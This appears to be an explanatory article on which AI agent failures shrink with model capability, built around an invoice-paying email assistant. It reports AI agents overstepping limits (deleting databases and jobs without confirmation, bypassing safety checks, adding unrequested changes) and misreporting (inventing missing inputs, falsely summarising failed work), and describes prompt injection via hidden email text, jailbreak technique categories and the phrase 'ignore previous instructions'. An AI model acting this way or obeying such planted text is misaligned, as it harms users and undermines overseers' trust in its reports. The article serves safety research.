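# Which AI agent safety failures shrink as models improve, and which need system design

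## What is an AI agent, and in what ways can it fail?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools such as email, a web browser or a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands). A language model by itself only produces text, but when software connects it to tools, that text can send a message, delete a folder or move money.

Some agent failures become rarer as models become more capable, meaning that they do better on benchmarks that do not test safety. Others become rarer only when developers train against them, and others persist unless the software around the model limits what it can do. Anyone who builds or buys an agent needs to know which kind they face, because waiting for a better model helps only with the first.

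The meaning of "agent" took years to settle. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about attacks on language models since 2022, avoided the word until September 2025. He then defined it in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agents almost identically, but adds that the model acts on behalf of a human user. This matters for safety because many attacks turn an agent against its user.

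### The loop, step by step

Take an email assistant that can search its user's mailbox and make payments from their bank account. The user types "pay the invoice Dana sent me". Dana is a freelance designer, and her invoice is for $1,240.

Before the model runs, ordinary software prepares its input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an email assistant can work the same way. The input includes a system prompt with standing instructions from the operator (the business that built the assistant), a description of each tool and the arguments it takes, and some facts about the setting. The user's request comes last. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that models process.

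The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The model cannot run the tool. The surrounding software does that, appends the call and its result to the input, and sends the whole sequence back to the model. Paying Dana might take four passes:

| Pass | New text in the input | Who wrote it | What the model produces |
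|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, tool descriptions, the request | Operator and user | A call to search the mailbox for "Dana invoice" |
| 2 | A list of matching emails | Whoever sent them | A call to open one email and its attachment |
| 3 | The email and the invoice | Dana, or someone using her name | A call to pay $1,240 to the account on the invoice |
| 4 | A payment confirmation | The bank | A message telling the user that the payment went through |

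By the last pass, the input mixes text from the operator, the user, the bank and anyone whose email matched the search. In Codex, as Bolin explains, each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the conversation history carries over when the user sends another message. So a sentence added on the second pass is still there on the fourth, and can still influence a payment the user requests ten minutes later. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When the input grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

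Untrusted content is anything in the input that someone other than the user or the operator could have written. Dana's email is untrusted even if Dana is honest, because the assistant's only evidence that she wrote it is the name on the message.

### The model and the harness

The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. Bolin sometimes calls the harness itself "the agent". InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex harness does not depend on one particular model, so a company can replace the model or improve the harness separately.

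In the invoice example, the model picks which email to open and what figure to put in the payment call. The people who write the harness decide whether a payment tool exists and whether a transfer above $500 needs the user's approval. Codex runs shell commands in a restricted environment called a sandbox, and it places a message in the input that describes the sandbox to the model. The sandbox enforces the limits, not the message, and it covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user adds from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

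Model-level defences change the model's own behaviour, usually by training. System-level defences set a limit outside the model, such as a permission, an isolated environment or a rule about where data may go. Christodorescu and colleagues explain the difference through the "trusted computing base", the part of a computer system that its security depends on. In conventional systems that part is deterministic. If the hardware marks a region of memory as non-executable, no code in that region runs, whatever an attacker writes there. Training a model never to do something only makes that behaviour unlikely, and how unlikely depends on the input. If a gatekeeper blocks 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can still search for the 1% that get through.

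System-level defences also have a weakness, because somebody has to state the rule they enforce. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's job changes with each request. The right policy for "pay the invoice Dana sent me" allows one payment, to Dana, for the amount she billed, while the right policy for "summarise Dana's invoice" allows no payment. Nobody wrote either policy beforehand, so it has to be worked out from the request, which is itself error-prone.

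Two common measures are hard to place in this division. The first is human approval, which fits best among system-level defences because the harness stops and waits for the answer, though a tired person may approve without checking. Christodorescu and colleagues put it on a separate "user" level. The second is a classifier, often a second, smaller model, that screens inputs or actions. It runs outside the main model, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups it with the model's defences because its outputs are also probabilistic.

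### Five ways to get the payment wrong

An agent can fail by **misreading** its input. For example, a scanned invoice shows $1,240.00, but the model drops the decimal point and pays $124,000. The request was clear and nobody attacked the system, so a model that read the invoice correctly would have paid the right amount.

**Overreach.** While searching the mailbox, the agent finds an overdue electricity bill and pays that too. The bill is genuine, the amount is correct, and the user may even be grateful, but they authorised only one payment. Anthropic classes both overreach and misreading as "model misbehavior", its term for harmful actions that no one asked for. The two should be treated separately, because being better at reading invoices doesn't help an agent determine how far a user's permission extends.

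A **jailbreak** is an input with which the user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Here the user is the wrongdoer, and the harm falls on someone else. For example, the user asks the assistant to change Dana's invoice to $4,240 so that his employer will reimburse him for more than he paid. The model refuses, but it produces the invoice when he describes it as a prop for a fraud-awareness course. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts the manual techniques by the weakness they exploit. Some set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character without rules or to open its reply with an agreement. Others put the request into a form that the model understands but its safety training may not have covered, such as a cipher or a less common language.

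**Injection.** In indirect prompt injection, or injection for short, a third party plants instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent acts against its user. For example, a stranger sends an email that mentions Dana and an invoice, so the assistant's search returns it. The email contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to send all invoice payments to a new account and leave the change out of their reports. The model complies, and the user sees a confirmation that doesn't mention the change. The attacker needs only what NIST calls "resource control", the ability to alter something the model will take in. The stranger doesn't have to log in to the assistant or know much about how it works.

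In a **forgery**, a criminal sends an invoice in Dana's name, with her logo, a plausible amount and the criminal's own account number. The agent does what its user asked, but on a false premise, and a human bookkeeper could easily make the same payment. The invoice contains no instruction addressed to an AI, so a model that perfectly resisted planted instructions would still pay it. Evidence from outside the email would help, such as the account number on the last payment to Dana.

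Coding agents face attacks of this last kind too. In *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, Willison (2026) describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to unpack an archive containing a file called struct.py. When the agent then ran code that loaded a standard Python component, Python executed the attacker's file instead. A reader objected that this was not prompt injection, since the model had never obeyed an instruction from the website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack".

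Injection and forgery are sometimes hard to tell apart. "Please note that our bank details have changed" is an ordinary line in a business letter, and it works as both information and an instruction. Some instructions from outside are also legitimate. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a tool's documentation has to change an agent's behaviour, or the agent could not learn to use the tool. They distinguish a legitimate change from an injection by where the text came from and how much it changes the agent's behaviour.

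### Where the idea of injection came from

Planted instructions were a problem before agents were common. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples involving GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. He prompted it to translate text from English into French, but the text included an instruction to ignore those directions and output a phrase he had chosen. GPT-3 output the phrase, and did so again after he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

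A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack "prompt injection" after SQL injection, a long-standing flaw in software that uses databases. A program with this flaw inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command, so a visitor who enters a fragment of command language as a "username" can delete a table. Applications built on GPT-3 inserted user input into their prompts in the same way. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, and Willison hoped for something similar in language models. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew of no reliable defence. By April 2023 he had concluded that this separation was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to reproduce in current models, which take in instructions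 and data as a single stream.

Early attackers typed their text straight into the application. When a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of "remote work", strangers soon got it to issue threats. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that if an application retrieves web pages or emails, anyone who can write one can reach the model without joining the conversation. The paper demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text invisible to a page's human visitor could steer the model. It argued that letting a model with retrieval process untrusted text is like running a stranger's code. It also anticipated attacks on email assistants, including worms, which are messages that make an assistant forward them to other people, whose assistants forward them again.

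The term "indirect prompt injection" implies a direct form, which NIST and Anthropic describe differently. NIST defines direct prompt injection as an attack by the application's main user, who adds instructions that compete with more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. It defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack by the main user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. Anthropic uses "direct prompt injection" for a case in which the user is innocent. In an internal security exercise, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Because the employee entered the prompt, the model could not identify the attack from the source of the text.

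Willison wants to keep jailbreaks out of the category of prompt injection, and in *Adversarial Machine Learning* he criticised an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy for including them. In *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, Willison (2025) argues that a company that buys an "injection" filter built from known jailbreaks may block a user who is trying to coax a napalm recipe out of the model, but let through an email that asks the assistant to forward the latest sales figures. The email's request contains nothing forbidden in itself and is wrong only because of who made it.

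### How researchers count failures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that succeed. It depends on what counts as a success and what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with scenarios close to the invoice example. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attacker controls part of a marketing email. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. A looser criterion would have produced more successes. Competitors could also try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging, so dividing by submissions would give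 a higher rate than dividing by tries.

A criminal can send more than one email, which is why researchers also report ASR at *k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

ASR at *k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1% and attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent. If the 1% average comes from one scenario in a hundred where the attack always works and ninety-nine where it never does, repeating the attack doesn't help, and ASR at 100, averaged over the scenarios, is still 1%. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, succeeds more often than independent attempts would.

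In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or revises the attack using knowledge of the defence it faces. A static test only replays a fixed list of old attacks. If the email assistant's filter looks for the word "ignore", it blocks the attacks on the list and looks excellent, but an adaptive attacker can avoid that word by rewriting the injection as a polite notice from accounts payable. Willison describes several ways to automate the search for attacks. In one, a language model proposes attacks, other models score them, and the best are revised further. In another, an attacking model is trained with reinforcement learning by interacting with the defended system and seeing its outputs. People can also search for attacks by hand.

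An agent can also achieve a low ASR by refusing legitimate tasks. An assistant that refuses every payment would never send money to a thief, but it would not pay Dana either. Researchers can detect this loss by measuring utility, the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes, with the defence on and with it off.

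## How can one tell whether a failure will shrink as models improve?

Suppose the email assistant sends Dana's $1,240 to the wrong account. The model may have misread a digit in the account number, obeyed hidden text in a stranger's email, or correctly copied the number from a forged invoice. A log of tool names would look the same in all three cases. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that an expected payment call can still send money to an unauthorised account. More accurate reading would prevent the misread digit but not the payment to the account on the forged invoice.

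Predicting whether a failure will shrink as models improve requires sorting failures by cause. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) criticises taxonomies that group failures by symptom. Such taxonomies can label both an agent stuck in an endless loop and an agent that gradually breaks a safety rule as "planning failure", although the two need different repairs.

### Three tests

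One test is whether the model has the information it needs to act correctly. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The model can't tell from the email whether that is true. They argue informally that in such cases any fixed policy must either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests.

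Suppose, in the invoice example, that a genuine invoice and a forged one give the model identical text, and that the model pays with probability *q*. It wrongly withholds Dana's money with probability 1 − *q* when the invoice is genuine, and wrongly pays the criminal with probability *q* when it is forged. These error rates add up to 1 whatever *q* is, so no model can lower both. The account number on Dana's last payment would distinguish the two invoices. A more capable model might think to look it up, but it can do so only if somebody has given the assistant access to the payment history.

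The user's request can also help a model recognize a planted instruction. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. "Pay Dana $1,240 at her usual account" leaves nothing open. "Pay the invoice Dana sent me" lets the invoice determine the amount and the account, and "do whatever Dana's email asks" lets the email determine even the action. Attacks succeeded far more often on requests that left the action open, which give the model little to compare a planted instruction with.

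One test is whether someone is searching for inputs on which the model fails. If a model misreads one invoice in 10,000, honest suppliers will rarely trigger the error, but a dishonest supplier who learns which layout causes it can use that layout every time. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of safety when an adversary chooses the inputs. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against prompt injections that were revised in response to earlier successes. One defence, a filter called PIGuard, had blocked every attack on a fixed list when it protected an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the revised attacks succeeded 28% of the time.

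*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many of the planted instructions an agent meets on the open web today are crude. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and many came from site owners trying to protect their content or detect bots. When the researchers tried such instructions on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models reading plain text. However, the search relied on known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would have missed an instruction worded as a polite notice from accounts payable. An attacker who stands to gain $1,240 also has more reason to revise the text.

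One test is whether a low failure rate is enough or a guarantee is needed. A firm that pays 50,000 invoices a year and misreads one in 10,000 will make about five mistakes, which a bookkeeper can correct. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) accepts a residual failure rate of a few percent for content quality, but not for irreversible actions, because an attacker can retry.

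Training may be unable to guarantee that a model never confuses trusted and untrusted text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that if a model processes both kinds of text through the same internal representations, and those representations overlap, even the best possible method will sometimes mistake one for the other. By this argument, the failure rate could be very low but not zero.

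### Five classes of failure

The three tests suggest a provisional taxonomy. The trends in the last column are predictions, to be checked against measurements.

| Class | In the invoice example | What the tests indicate | Predicted trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of competence | The model reads $1,240.00 as $124,000 | The information is there, nobody is attacking, and a low rate is usually enough | Falls as capability rises |
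| Misjudged scope or permission | The agent also pays the electricity bill | The request only partly states what the user allows | Falls with training and clearer permissions, and unevenly with capability |
| Manipulation by an adversary | Hidden text redirects the payment, or the user coaxes the model into inflating an invoice | The model often has enough information, but someone is searching for its weak points | Falls where developers train against it, partly recovers as attackers adapt, and does not reach zero |
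| Missing information or authority | A forged invoice carries the criminal's account number | The model cannot know, or cannot prevent, what is wrong | Stays level until the system supplies the missing check or limit |
| Harm from steps that are each acceptable alone | The agent pays in three parts of about $413, each below the $500 that needs approval | The problem is visible only across steps | Uncertain, and may worsen as agents do more |

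Some failures fit two rows and are best classified by which change would have prevented the harm. Forgery, for example, involves an adversary, but it belongs with missing information because it exploits what the model cannot check.

Overreach needs its own row because neither skill nor resistance to injection reliably prevents it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave a model a tool for sending email, but the user authorised only reading tasks, such as writing a summary. Llama-3.3-70B still replied to about half of the ordinary emails. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained to resist injection, replied to 85%. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of agents that take more privileges than a job requires, found that larger models within a family were not always more restrained. Safety scores also fell steeply when requests no longer came close to stating the level of permission needed. On one task,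 every model's score fell by more than 67 percentage points.

"Missing authority" covers cases where the harm bypasses the model. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenClaw, an always-on agent that runs on its user's computer, and two related platforms. Plugins for these agents run inside the harness with its full privileges. On platforms without extra protection, malicious plugins succeeded in 100% of trials with each of the five models tested. A malicious invoice-reading plugin could copy the user's bank password while the model paid Dana correctly. The remedy is to give plugins fewer privileges, which a smarter model cannot do from inside the conversation.

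Niu and colleagues also observe that many of the most serious failures arise between components, for instance when an agent stores outside content in its memory and later treats it as authoritative. This observation is the evidence for the last row of the table, but it doesn't show whether such failures will shrink as models improve. A more capable model might notice that three small payments evade the approval rule, but it might also think of splitting the payment when a weaker model would not.

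### What "scaling" runs together

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in at least three ways: it is more capable, it has had different safety training, and it may use more compute at run time to reason at length before it acts. If it resists prompt injection better, any of the three could be responsible.

Changing safety training and capability one at a time makes it clearer which one reduces failures. *RAISED* (2026) trained an existing model, Qwen3.8-27B, to resist prompt injection. The attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated workplace tools, fell from 5.8% to 0.9%, while general capability stayed about the same, so greater capability can't explain the improvement. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so the result doesn't show how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on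 agent failures, also concludes that targeted safety training reduced vulnerability much more than capability gains alone would predict.

The effect of run-time compute is harder to isolate. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compared models that reason before answering with models that do not. Attempts to slip a harmful script into a web page succeeded 4.4% of the time against reasoning models and 33.1% of the time against the others. But the reasoning models did worse against some subtler attacks, including ones refined by automated search. Reasoning models are also trained differently, so the comparison mixes the effects of training and run-time compute. Running one model at several reasoning budgets would separate them.

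### Correlating safety with capability

Researchers can also compare many existing models and ask whether the more capable ones are safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for dozens of models. Their title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. The method has three steps:

1. Collect every model's scores on a set of capability benchmarks (Ren and colleagues used 12, covering knowledge, mathematics and reasoning), and rescale each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
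2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its weighted total. Among 26 chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation in scores.
3. Rank the models by capability and again by safety, with higher always meaning safer, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

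With *n* models and no ties, and with *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's ρ runs from −1, where the rankings are reversed, to 1, where they match. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, four of them differ by one place between the two rankings. The sum of the squared rank differences, Σ*d*², is then 4, and ρ is 0.8.

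Results differed sharply between benchmarks labelled as tests of robustness. On ANLI, a set of reading questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong, the correlation with capability was 0.82. On three sets of jailbreaks, it was between −0.28 and −0.43, so the more capable models of the time tended to be slightly worse at resisting them. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to give less weight to problems that larger models will probably solve anyway, and to work on those that will persist.

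That advice relies on a correlation among existing models to predict how future ones will behave, but the correlation can change. If all developers adopted a safety technique that worked best on strong models, robustness would start to rise with capability, even though capability alone had not produced the increase. Ren and colleagues recommend looking for techniques with this effect.

Later work on agents finds mostly weak links between capability and safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined two knowledge tests into a capability score. The score correlated at 0.60 with success on simulated retail tasks, but at only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks among 21 models. The jailbreak correlation was 0.34 in an expanded set of 41 models, but the uncertainty is too large to say that the relationship had changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier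 AI Trends Report* (2025) gives an R² of 0.097 for capability and robustness to attack, so a straight line through the data accounts for less than 10% of the variation. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's findings, Davies (2025) credits recent improvements mainly to developers' investment in defences.

Even without an attacker, the link between capability and robustness can be weak. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) measured how much agents' performance fell after removing information from their inputs, adding irrelevant material or inserting errors. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend across ten models was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on a general capability index, yet on a set of professional tasks one lost 4.4% of its score and the other lost 46.6%. Errors of competence may therefore shrink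 less smoothly than the table predicts.

### Misleading comparisons

A correlation across developers can run opposite to the trend within each one. Suppose one developer trains its models heavily to resist injection. They score 80 and 90 on a capability test, and attacks against them succeed 2% and 4% of the time. A second developer does little such training, and its models score 50 and 60, with attack success rates of 20% and 30%. Across all four models, higher capability is associated with fewer successful attacks, even though each developer's more capable model is the more vulnerable one. In the competition described earlier, Dziemian and colleagues judged that model family and training recipe mattered more than capability. Wang and colleagues found that correlations within single developers varied in sign and averaged near zero, though each developer contributed only a few models.

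Comparing models within one family doesn't remove every confound. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on injections planted in files, terminal output and other material that coding agents read. Among the Qwen models, attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time against the smallest and 25.7% against the largest, but the smallest also belonged to a newer generation, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5, 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, an order that matches neither size nor release date.

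A trend seen in a small sample of models can be due to chance. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising that a harmless record of an agent's actions was harmless and not carrying out harmful tasks. The correlation between these two kinds of safety was −0.64, but across 18 models it was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

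A saturated benchmark can completely hide differences between models. Wang and colleagues scored 22 models on one well-known jailbreak prompt, and 11 of them refused every request. Those 11 tie for first place, however much they differ against other attacks. No model had a perfect score when results were averaged over three jailbreak prompts. A perfect score on an old attack may mean only that developers have trained against it.

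Weak models can look safe because they cannot carry out the attack. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) placed malicious instructions in tool descriptions. The five most capable models followed them in over 89% of cases, while some smaller models "failed safely" because they lost track of the steps. *ToolHazard* (2026) similarly attributes the lower success rate of attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small model, to its weaker ability to follow instructions. Scoring rules can also give less capable models better safety scores. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, measures how much of the task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails counts as safer than one that succeeds.

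Splitting the rate in two makes the problem visible:

P(harm) = P(agent attempts it) × P(agent completes it, given an attempt)

If a weak model attempts 80% of injected tasks and completes 10% of those, the attack success rate is 8%. If a strong model attempts only 20% but completes 90% of those, the rate is 18%. More attacks succeed against the strong model even though it is much harder to manipulate. The attempt rate is therefore the right measure of whether susceptibility falls with capability, but deciding which model to deploy requires the attack success rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point about GPT-5, which a benchmark may rate as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs that GPT-2 cannot.

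Low capability gives a model little protection against attacks. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B completed only 17.5% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, yet attacks on it succeeded at the third-highest rate among the 19 models.

For failures without an attacker, Xu and colleagues account for a model's weakness by dividing the points it loses on altered tasks by its score on unaltered ones. On one benchmark, Kimi-K3's score fell from 32 to 23 and GLM-5.2's from 16 to 7.1. Both lost about nine points, but that was 28% of Kimi-K3's original score and 56% of GLM-5.2's.

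The test setup can also make a model look safer than it is. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short. They warn against treating that figure as evidence of robustness.

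## Which failures that involve no attacker shrink with capability?

An agent can fail without an attacker, for example by paying $124,000 instead of $1,240, or by paying an electricity bill without permission. More capable models make fewer mistakes on clearly specified tasks, though their consistency across repeated attempts improves more slowly. Whether an agent stays within its permissions and reports honestly on its work depends more on its training and instructions than on its capability.

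### Success on average and success every time

Suppose the email assistant pays 90% of invoices correctly. It might have a 90% chance of success with every invoice, or it might always succeed with typed invoices, which make up 90% of the total, and always fail with handwritten ones. The second case is easier to manage, because a bookkeeper can take over the handwritten invoices.

Running each task several times tells the two agents apart. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and its runs are independent, it succeeds on all *k* runs with probability *p*^*k*. The average of this figure over all tasks is called pass^*k*:

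pass^*k* = average of *p*^*k* over all tasks

The first agent's pass^*k* is 0.9^5, or about 59%, with five runs and about 35% with ten. The second agent's pass^*k* stays at 90% for any number of runs. For a given average success rate, pass^*k* is lowest when every task is equally likely to fail.

Some benchmark results use pass@*k* instead, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For the first agent, pass@5 is above 99.99%. This metric suits a programmer who can test five solutions and keep one that works, but not someone whose agent sends real money on every run.

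*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from success. For each task, it uses the share of runs that succeeded, *p̂*, to calculate (2*p̂* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Over many runs, the first invoice agent would score 0.64 and the second would score 1. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time on every task would score 0.81, so a weak model can look consistent because it nearly always fails.

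### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released better ones. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

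Each model attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off the random sampling that normally varies its wording. Outcomes still varied, because small rounding differences and server load can change a model's output. In further runs, the team reworded the requests, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but an overall reliability score rose much less. The score combines consistency, robustness to these changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Its components also moved differently:

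- **Tool faults and format changes** caused little trouble for most models.
- **Rewording a request** still lowered some models' accuracy, especially on GAIA. In customer service, few actions are possible, so a slight misreading often leads to the same action. On an open-ended task it can start the agent on a different search, and later steps add to the mistake.
- **Consistency** remained low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more. Consistent failure by the small models may also explain part of the difference.
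- **Stated confidence** came closer to the actual success rate. On GAIA, though, models didn't get better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An assistant that is 90% sure of every payment, and right 90% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell its user which payments to check.

The order of an agent's actions varied more than its choice of actions. Order can matter a great deal for payments. If an assistant looks up Dana's usual account only after paying, it takes the same actions as one that looks it up first, but it can't catch an error before the money is sent.

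The τ-bench results show wrong tool arguments most clearly. A language model reviewed the records for breaches of rules about customer identity, unauthorised changes and correct amounts. Each company's most capable models broke the fewest rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common breach for every model. This fits the prediction that errors of competence become less common as capability rises but don't disappear.

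Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfectly accurate model is perfectly consistent, but note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. The second point matters less to a business whose task stays the same. If invoices get no harder, a model's accuracy on them can approach 100%, and its consistency must then rise too. The objection is weaker for open-ended work, because people tend to give better agents harder jobs.

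### Destructive shortcuts and ignored limits

Errors of judgement have harmed real users. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both failures could happen even if the agent understood how to do the task.

Comparing three of Anthropic's models helps separate this kind of failure from lack of skill. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was then the most capable model the company had trained. Claude Fable 5 is the same model with extra safeguards against misuse. Claude Opus 4.8 was older and less capable. Claude Opus 5, released in July, was more capable than Opus 4.8 but not more capable overall than Fable 5.

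Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test built from real internal coding sessions in which Claude models had acted destructively without adequate permission, for example by deleting files or altering a live database. Anthropic's staff cut each session off just before the harmful action and let several models continue it for up to eight actions. Another model simulated the results of most tool calls, and a model judged the behaviour.

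Mythos 5 was destructive more often than Opus 4.8. It also bypassed safety checks and exceeded the user's request more often, and its destructive actions had wider effects, such as changing a shared database instead of local code. The test uses situations that have already gone wrong for some model, so its rates are much higher than in normal use. Anthropic flagged destructive behaviour in only 1–2% of sessions.

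The pattern reversed a month later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports results from about 3,200 sessions in which one model probed another across varied scenarios and a third scored the behaviour. Reckless tool use, meaning consequential, hard-to-reverse actions beyond the request, fell significantly. However, Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5.

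In one session, Opus 5 received a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. The user had asked it to "clean up the batch" in the previous turn. Opus 5 repeated the rule in its reasoning, decided that the earlier request was enough, and deleted 120 jobs. It had understood the rule, so better reading comprehension would not have prevented the deletion.

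Smaller oversteps were common in Opus 5's training, where the model often added unrequested fixes, tests and files to coding work. When one simulated user asked how a feature worked, the model found a bug while preparing to explain it. It considered asking whether to fix the bug, then fixed it, added six tests and offered to undo the changes. The model disclosed its additions in every episode that reviewers read in full, though sometimes only in part. Disclosure lets the user reverse an unwanted edit, but it would help much less after an unwanted payment.

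### Invented inputs and false reports of success

If a user asks an assistant to pay "the attached invoice" but attaches nothing, the assistant should say so. Anthropic tested this by giving models 500 prompts that referred to something missing, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation. Mythos 5 avoided inventing the missing material 82% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8, so it invented material twice as often. On another 500 prompts, which asked for work with a tool the model didn't have, the figures were 87% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 4.8.

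Anthropic attributes these results to Mythos 5's greater tendency to attempt an answer, which also helped it answer more knowledge questions correctly. The same tendency can both raise a capability score and lead an agent to make up an invoice number.

The risk is greater when the agent can act on something it has made up. In another of Anthropic's tests, models had to complete tasks on a computer that had been altered so that the intended method could not work. For example, a model asked to forward an email that didn't exist might write the email itself and send it. Mythos 5 used such workarounds slightly more often than Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview, an earlier and less capable model. Telling the model in its system prompt not to work around such problems reduced the rate.

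A model may falsely claim to have finished a task through inability, such as not noticing that a test failed, or through dishonesty, such as noticing the failure and leaving it out. Anthropic argues that dishonesty becomes a more likely explanation as models get better at spotting errors. In an experiment with flawed data, for example, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both noticed the problem in every case. In one case, an old script counted people with no recorded age as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected the script and told the user, while Mythos 5 left it alone and described the zeros as a "convention", though it did mention that they skewed the result.

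Anthropic also tested how honestly models summarise failed work. It gave them records of coding sessions with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and asked for a summary. Some requests were neutral and others began by praising the work. The sessions all came from training runs in which the original model had misled the user, so they were unusually likely to elicit misleading summaries.

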